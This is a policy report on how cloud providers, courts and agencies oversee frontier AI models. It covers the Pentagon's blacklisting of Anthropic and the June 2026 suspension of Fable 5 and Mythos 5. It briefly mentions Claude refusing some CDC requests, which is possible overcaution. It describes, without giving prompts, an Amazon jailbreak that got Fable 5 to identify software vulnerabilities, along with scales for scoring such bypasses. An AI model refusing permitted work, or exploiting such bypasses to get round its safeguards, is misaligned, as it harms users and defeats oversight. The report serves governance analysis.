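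A cloud provider can refuse or suspend a customer and report its suspicions to the authorities. It can do all this within hours, and its contracts usually let it suspend an account without proving anything in court. But a suspended customer can move to another provider, and the largest developers often use several. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider could stop them.

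Providers that sell access to a developer's model can learn much more because they can test it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes this testing for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test a new version before the Pentagon uses it, without Anthropic's supervision. A provider can also take what it finds to the government, as Amazon did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

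### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider can use its records to estimate how much computation went into a model:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. The total is then

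20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,180,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for presuming systemic risk. The customer would have passed that threshold on the fifteenth day. It would need about 145 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time exactly but has to estimate the utilisation. At 20% the total would be 2.1 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 5.2 × 10^25, so in this example the EU presumption applies either way. A bigger problem is that the provider may not be able to tell one training run from several. If the customer had divided the chips equally among five separate models, each would have used about 0.8 × 10^25 operations and stayed below the threshold.

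Such an estimate could help the EU's AI Office check whether a developer has understated how much computation it used. But the Commission addresses its information demands to the model's provider, so the AI Office would probably have to ask the developer for its cloud bills.

But the total doesn't show what the model can do. The same amount of computation could train a chatbot or a weather forecasting system. Developers also get more out of each operation every year, and they can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with far less computation. A model's performance also depends on how much computing power people give it after training, as UK AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed. Computation is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

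### Customer identification and remote access

In January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, as banks already must. The department proposed the rule three years later, adding a requirement to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not completed the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and it seems not to have done so since. Trump has also revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement.

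California's legislature passed a broader requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and be able to shut down those customers' work. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which became law a year later, has no such requirement.

Congress has concentrated on a different gap, which is remote access to chips. American companies need a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the rules generally don't stop a data centre in Southeast Asia, for example, from renting the same chips to a Chinese company over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for such remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January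 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The Senate had still not voted on the bill at the end of July, and Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

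Under the bill, officials could restrict remote access to an item if they found that its foreign use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. They could therefore block a customer from renting chips without showing anything about the model the customer was training. The department would decide later which chips, countries and uses to cover. The bill's definition of remote access extends to negligence, so providers would be wise to ask who their customers are. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill's aim, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. If so, some companies could keep renting chips to customers whom their competitors had to refuse.

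The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made it less clear whether the department needs the pending bill, because the order treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department took the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that the bill suggests Congress thinks the department lacks this power. If the courts accepted the department's new reading, it could regulate many more cloud services than the bill's sponsors seem to have in mind.

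### Cloud companies with a stake in the result

The companies that host the leading models are rarely impartial about them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and develops competing models. Google has the same roles, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that such partnerships can give the cloud company sensitive technical information that others don't have. A cloud company may therefore know more about a model than any public tester does, but it may also have more reasons to misrepresent the model.

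An investor may keep quiet about a flaw that would hurt the developer's value, while a competitor may exaggerate one, hoping officials will suspend a rival product. One company can be both, so outsiders can't correct for its bias by assuming it always runs in the same direction.

An authority should therefore treat a cloud company's report as a reason to run its own test. It should ask for the exact prompts, model version and settings so that a tester without a financial interest can repeat the work. It should also ask for the results of the same test on the cloud company's own models. A legal duty to report serious findings would also help, because the company could no longer pass on only those that suited it.

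### Buyers, supervisors and contracts

A government can decline to buy a model without proving that anyone broke the law. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, CAISI will support the evaluation of models at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI, according to NIST. The agreement connects a capable tester with a customer that developers want to please, but a refusal to buy would protect only the federal government's own use.

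The purchasing agency can act fast. On 27 February 2026 it announced that USAi would immediately suspend all of Anthropic's models, because of a social media post by the president rather than a test. Purchasing conditions can also loosen the limits on a model. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which would require suppliers to drop any stricter limits of their own.

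Bank supervisors can reach suppliers through the banks that depend on them. An EU law on banks' digital resilience, in force since January 2025, requires contracts for IT services that support an important function to give the bank and its supervisor inspection rights. EU authorities also oversee the most important suppliers directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a supplier doesn't deal with the risks the EU authorities identify, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service. American supervisors can examine companies that perform services for banks. All these supervisors could act if a model was likely to approve fraudulent payments but, like Britain's regulators, they couldn't act on dangers outside their field.

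Elsewhere, deployers have to rely mainly on their contracts. A large hospital group might negotiate notice of each new version, time to test it, prompt incident reports and the right to return to the old version. A small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

Contracts also let developers restrict deployers, but a developer may not know whether the deployer complies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, had no technical way to enforce the terms, and could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. An order meant to end all use of a model therefore has to bind the deployers that hold their own copies. If an authority had ordered Anthropic to withdraw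 the model, the company could have stopped supplying it, but the copies on Pentagon systems would have kept running until the Pentagon or its contractors switched them off.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon used its power over contractors against a developer in a dispute over those two restrictions. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two, partly because it thought Claude could not carry out lethal attacks reliably without human control. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

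The company refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced on social media that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to order this. The formal designation in early March was narrower, excluding Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from purchases for national security systems. A memo of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to contracts with the defence industry. MeriTalk describes the result as a ban on contractors using Anthropic's models for defence contracts. Contractors could presumably still have used Claude for work unrelated to those contracts, such as their own payroll.

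Many companies were more cautious than the formal ban required. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to defence. Anthropic feared that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and mentioned possible hidden "backdoors". The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had access to models after delivery, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's lawyers also cited an incident in 2025 in which a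 commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the repair.

No finding about a dangerous capability seems to have played a part in the designation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers could test every Claude model before using it, and the Pentagon did not explain in its record why those tests would miss hidden biases. Only Anthropic based its argument on what Claude could do, saying the model was not ready for autonomous warfare. In April, appeals judges in Washington also traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

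The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so two courts became involved. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. She also found that the law in her case concerned covert sabotage, so it didn't cover an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

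The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the parallel designation under the second law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law did not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

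On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

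The Washington court's reasoning would give the Pentagon wide freedom to exclude AI developers. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested that the Pentagon had a legitimate concern even without a remote "kill switch": "The model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the remark and notes that unpredictability isn't unique to Anthropic. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI developer it fell out with, whatever tests of the developer's models showed. A legislature that wanted such a power to serve safety could require a written technical finding, open to challenge, before officials order contractors to stop using a model, while still letting each agency choose its own suppliers.

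### What remains possible with open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recover all the copies. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Even so, removing a file from the main download sites makes it harder for casual users to find.

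Cloud providers can refuse to offer an open model and can suspend customers who misuse it. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, so a criminal who wanted to attack thousands of targets at once might well have to rent them. The provider would struggle to identify the criminal before the attack, because running a model takes far less computation than training one, and the bill would resemble those of thousands of legitimate businesses.

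Regulators can still act against a service built on the model. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, over its handling of personal data. In the same week Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's open model R1 on their clouds. The Italian block made sense because the regulator was worried about where users' data went, which depends on who runs the service. It would have achieved little against a dangerous ability in the model itself.

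Evaluators can also keep testing an open model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. From a good test, public buyers can learn what to avoid, and companies can decide which weaknesses to fix first. Authorities can also prepare before an ability reaches open models. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year after an alarming result from a new closed model before anyone can download something similar.

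## From finding to order: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a cloud company's report about Fable 5 led to a federal order within about a day. It was the first time the US government had forced a developer to take a frontier model off the market. Officials could act so quickly because export control law did not require them to prove anything about the model. Most complaints about the order stem from this lack of a proof requirement.

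| Date (Eastern time) | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release of Fable 5; release of Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | The administration |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter requires a licence for any foreign access to either model | The commerce secretary, reportedly with the president's approval |
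| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models go offline worldwide | Anthropic |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a list of American organisations | The commerce secretary |
| 30 June | The controls on both models end | The commerce secretary |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

### How Amazon's report reached the White House

The government had a chance to examine Fable 5 before its release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In Axios'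 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source also on Anthropic's side makes a weaker claim, that the company had announced the release date several times and nobody objected.

After the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. They told Anthropic first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the discovery on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks, and Jassy did so the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models, but the order that followed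 covered only Anthropic's.

The finding reached a senior official quickly because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled. It would probably have reached one anyway, since Axios reports that at least five other companies had contacted the administration by the next morning. No office was responsible for receiving and checking such reports, so a technical finding about computer security went to the Treasury secretary.

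Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to issue an order some of them already wanted.

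### Who decided, and what CAISI contributed

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently played a smaller part. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on bringing the models back.

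CAISI played only a small part. It seems to have run tests days before the shutdown, but they probably didn't cover Amazon's technique, because officials heard about it only the day before the order. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, gave Congress a different impression in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account. If CAISI assessed the bypass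 before the letter went out, it had about a day. A dated summary of the assessment would settle the question, but the administration had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its reports on models.

Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Commerce doesn't need their agreement to tell a company that it needs a licence. Commerce could therefore cut off all of a model's foreign users with less consultation than it would need to license access for one of them.

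### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. Under the deemed-export rule, that included those living in the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

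The letter cited two grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

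Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion a factual basis, but considers it unprecedented to use a rule about particular countries for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to get around, since a spy agency can use a company in a third country. That is a reasonable argument for a broad order, but it could justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to spies.

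The first ground raises a procedural problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to it. Export law fits the weights best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build cyberattack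 software, for example, but most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

Commerce's earlier opinions on cloud software and the pending Remote Access Security Act both support the doubters. Harvard Law Review considers the possible reply that access gives away the technology little by little through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The article responds that engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. The comparison is good, although a court might think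 distillation is the more realistic threat.

No court ruled on whether Commerce's order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order.

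### The dispute over the evidence

The officials' case starts from the fact that Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so someone who got past all of them would have a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. On 13 June Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around the safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as basing his account on conversations with people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

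Anthropic and Sacks both say that the company argued the finding was minor and kept the model online. Their accounts differ on how much warning it got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Anthropic could not have trained a new filter in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model, as it did that evening. Whether the request was reasonable depends on how dangerous the bypass was and how long the pause would have lasted.

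Anthropic tested the first of these by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic lists, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its results need independent confirmation. But anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the tests, so a false claim would have been risky.

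The company also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has advised the government on export controls. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known vulnerabilities and code with deliberately planted flaws, and that the report described no new vulnerabilities in real software. She thought officials had misread it, because defenders need the same help to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic chose her, so she wasn't neutral, but she had at least read the report. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, an official told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether Amazon's researchers found a new vulnerability. More than 80 security professionals, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter making a similar argument.

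Given this evidence, Amazon's researchers probably got little from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere. The evidence is weaker on what a more determined attacker could have got with the same technique, because Amazon's results, like those of any capability test, set only a lower bound. Officials may have suspected that a bypass this simple would also work for more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and Moussouris's description is consistent with that. A better test would have tried variations of the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do.

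Officials also had some reason not to accept Anthropic's word about severity. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix the problems. But the government didn't have to choose between Anthropic's word and Amazon's, because it could turn to CAISI.

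A suspected breach of Mythos may have mattered as much as the bypass. Tom's Hardware reports that the news outlet Semafor cited a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the bypass. If the suspicion was a reason for the order, the comparison tests were not relevant to it, and Anthropic never had a chance to address it. The suspicion would also explain why the order included Mythos 5, since that model's approved users already had it with fewer safeguards and gained nothing new from a way around Fable 5's.

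Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. His comment made the government's technical case harder to believe, though it doesn't show why Lutnick acted.

### How the models came back

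On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed under the controls for another four days. Mythos 5 was the less restricted model, but the government knew who would be using it.

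For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model less useful for defence.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". No other public source confirms this. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led to the order. If CAISI had given an opinion on 12 June, it might have advised against a shutdown.

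In return for an end to the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Its own announcement contains more commitments. When a model is a real advance in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its engineers. It will also tell officials about serious bypasses and provide computing power for government tests. The administration thus used an order to get better access to later models, only weeks after presenting such access as voluntary.

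These promises are hard to enforce fairly because nobody outside the talks knows their exact terms. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion against the government, but anyone with a copy of the letter can check these omissions.

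### Scoring the bypass

The two sides had no common measure of how serious a bypass is. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a bypass on four criteria and add up the results:

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The bypass of June 2026 |
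|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities well beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of target and attack | Probably low: several vulnerabilities, but no sign of help with a complete attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill with AI models to turn it into an attack | Uncertain: the requests were simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
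| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain it | Low while Amazon's report was confidential, high once journalists described it |

Under Anthropic's draft, a finding's rating depends heavily on the first criterion, capability gain. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding gets a 0 overall, however easy the bypass is to find and use. The two sides disputed whether the bypass that took two models offline provided any gain. On Anthropic's evidence, it would have been merely informational. But if officials were right that it gave attackers even a modest new ability, the other criteria would count too, and a simple technique that newspapers had described would score high for discoverability and perhaps for ease of use.

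The scale is still useful because it directs attention to a question that a laboratory can answer. The rule about zero gain is also sensible, since withdrawing a model for something that a dozen others will do achieves little. But Anthropic wrote the scale during a dispute in which this rule supported its own position, so somebody else should do the scoring. Each score also needs a date, because evaluators measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, and the same bypass can become less serious when rival models catch up.

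*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a competing version. Its criteria are how many kinds of request a bypass works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are, and how widely available it is. The long-task criterion is a useful addition because Mythos 5 is most dangerous when it works through an attack by itself. More importantly, CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass and try it on other companies' models. The government would then match its response to the result, from asking for a repair to cutting off public access.

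### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models but released them only to customers the government had cleared. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 such customers. OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities before the launch, and the officials had asked for a limited release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the national security concerns came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. Transformer reports that CAISI was again only marginally involved.

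*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, for clearance, OpenAI sent names to the government and the government responded. The company called this a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default". It also said that Sol had not crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

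This was much better for customers than the suspension of Fable 5, because nobody lost a product they were already using. Testers could also study the model while only a few organisations had it. But the government's decision was no easier to examine. The government published no criteria for choosing customers, and because it had made a request rather than issued an order, a rejected customer would have had little to challenge in court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the arrangement since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, though it came only two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

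### What a sound procedure would have needed

The government should have said in advance what would justify an order. An official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos had to go through the administration. That is a rough trigger, but developers had to learn about it from the press. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer. The trigger for cases like this one could be that a bypass gives the public a dangerous ability that no widely available model offers, and the developer has not closed the bypass within a set time.

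CAISI should then have given a written opinion on whether those facts were present. There was time for at least a preliminary opinion. By the night of 12 June Anthropic had checked whether other models could do what Amazon's report described, and CAISI could have made the same comparison if somebody had asked it that morning. The officials in charge could still have overruled CAISI, since they might have had intelligence it lacked, but they would have had to do so in writing, and Congress could later have asked them why.

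Anthropic also needed to know what to fix. It had Amazon's report but could only presume that the order was based on it. The usual objection to giving notice is that delay is dangerous when attackers may already be using a bypass. An authority could avoid that delay by suspending the model at once for a few days, sending its evidence to the developer the same day, and letting the suspension lapse unless a technical opinion supported it. This would have been stricter than the June order in one respect, because it would have explicitly covered American users. They lost access under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

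Lutnick could have issued a narrower order from the beginning. Two weeks after his first letter, he exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. If the first letter had included those exemptions, defenders would have kept their most capable tool, and all of Anthropic's engineers could have worked on the repair. For Fable 5, he could have required the company to send security-related programming requests to a weaker model until it had a better filter. That would have annoyed programmers for a while, but other customers could have kept using Fable 5 as before. If Lutnick's real concern was Chinese access to Mythos, he needed a different order, such as one requiring Anthropic to check every organisation with an account.

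Finally, someone other than the officials who issued the order should have been able to review it within days. The House members asked Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. Anthropic had asked for a legal process for blocking unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for one shortly before the letter arrived, so the company was not objecting to government power as such. But Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Legion's case became pointless within about a week, so ordinary courts would be too slow for the first review. Congress could still let a court rule on the legality of such an order after it has ended, so that future developers and commerce secretaries know what the law allows.

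## Checking that an order or a penalty changes behaviour

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. But no official is present when a developer decides whether to run a required test or report an incident, and the developer may break the rule if it expects to gain more than it risks.

### When a penalty deters

Economists often analyse such choices with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to get more out of it than they could by spending their time and money on something else. For a company that neither seeks nor avoids risk, this leads to a simple condition. Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the rule, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that an authority detects the breach and proves it. The company keeps *G* and pays *F* with probability *p*, so on average it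 ends up with *G* − *pF*. The penalty deters if that is negative, which means

*p* × *F* > *G*

The chance of proof depends on epistemic power, and the penalty depends on coercive power. Because the condition multiplies the two, a high value for one can't make up for a value close to zero for the other. UK AISI might well notice that a developer had overstated its safeguards, but it can't impose a penalty, so *F* is zero. If a regulator can fine a company billions but has nobody able to recognise a doctored test report, the chance of proof is close to zero.

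Between these extremes, a government can to some extent trade the chance of punishment against its severity. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more severely. But a legislature short of testers would soon need absurd penalties if it relied on this. If a company gains €200 million and the chance of proof is 1%, the fine has to exceed €20 billion to deter it. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very severe, which can lower the chance that anyone pays it.

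The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* finds that most studies support a deterrent effect of the probability of punishment, and to a lesser degree of its severity. The studies cover ordinary crime, and a company with a large legal department may respond more to the size of a fine than a burglar does to the length of a sentence. They are still a reason to hire more testers, which makes punishment more likely, before raising the maximum fine.

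### The maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum | What it covers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of a provider's duties; refused or misleading information; refused access to a model; ignored measures | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate documents; false statements; unreported incidents; breach of the developer's own framework | Attorney general, in court |
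| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same | Attorney general, in court, from 1 January 2027 |

The American figures come from the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

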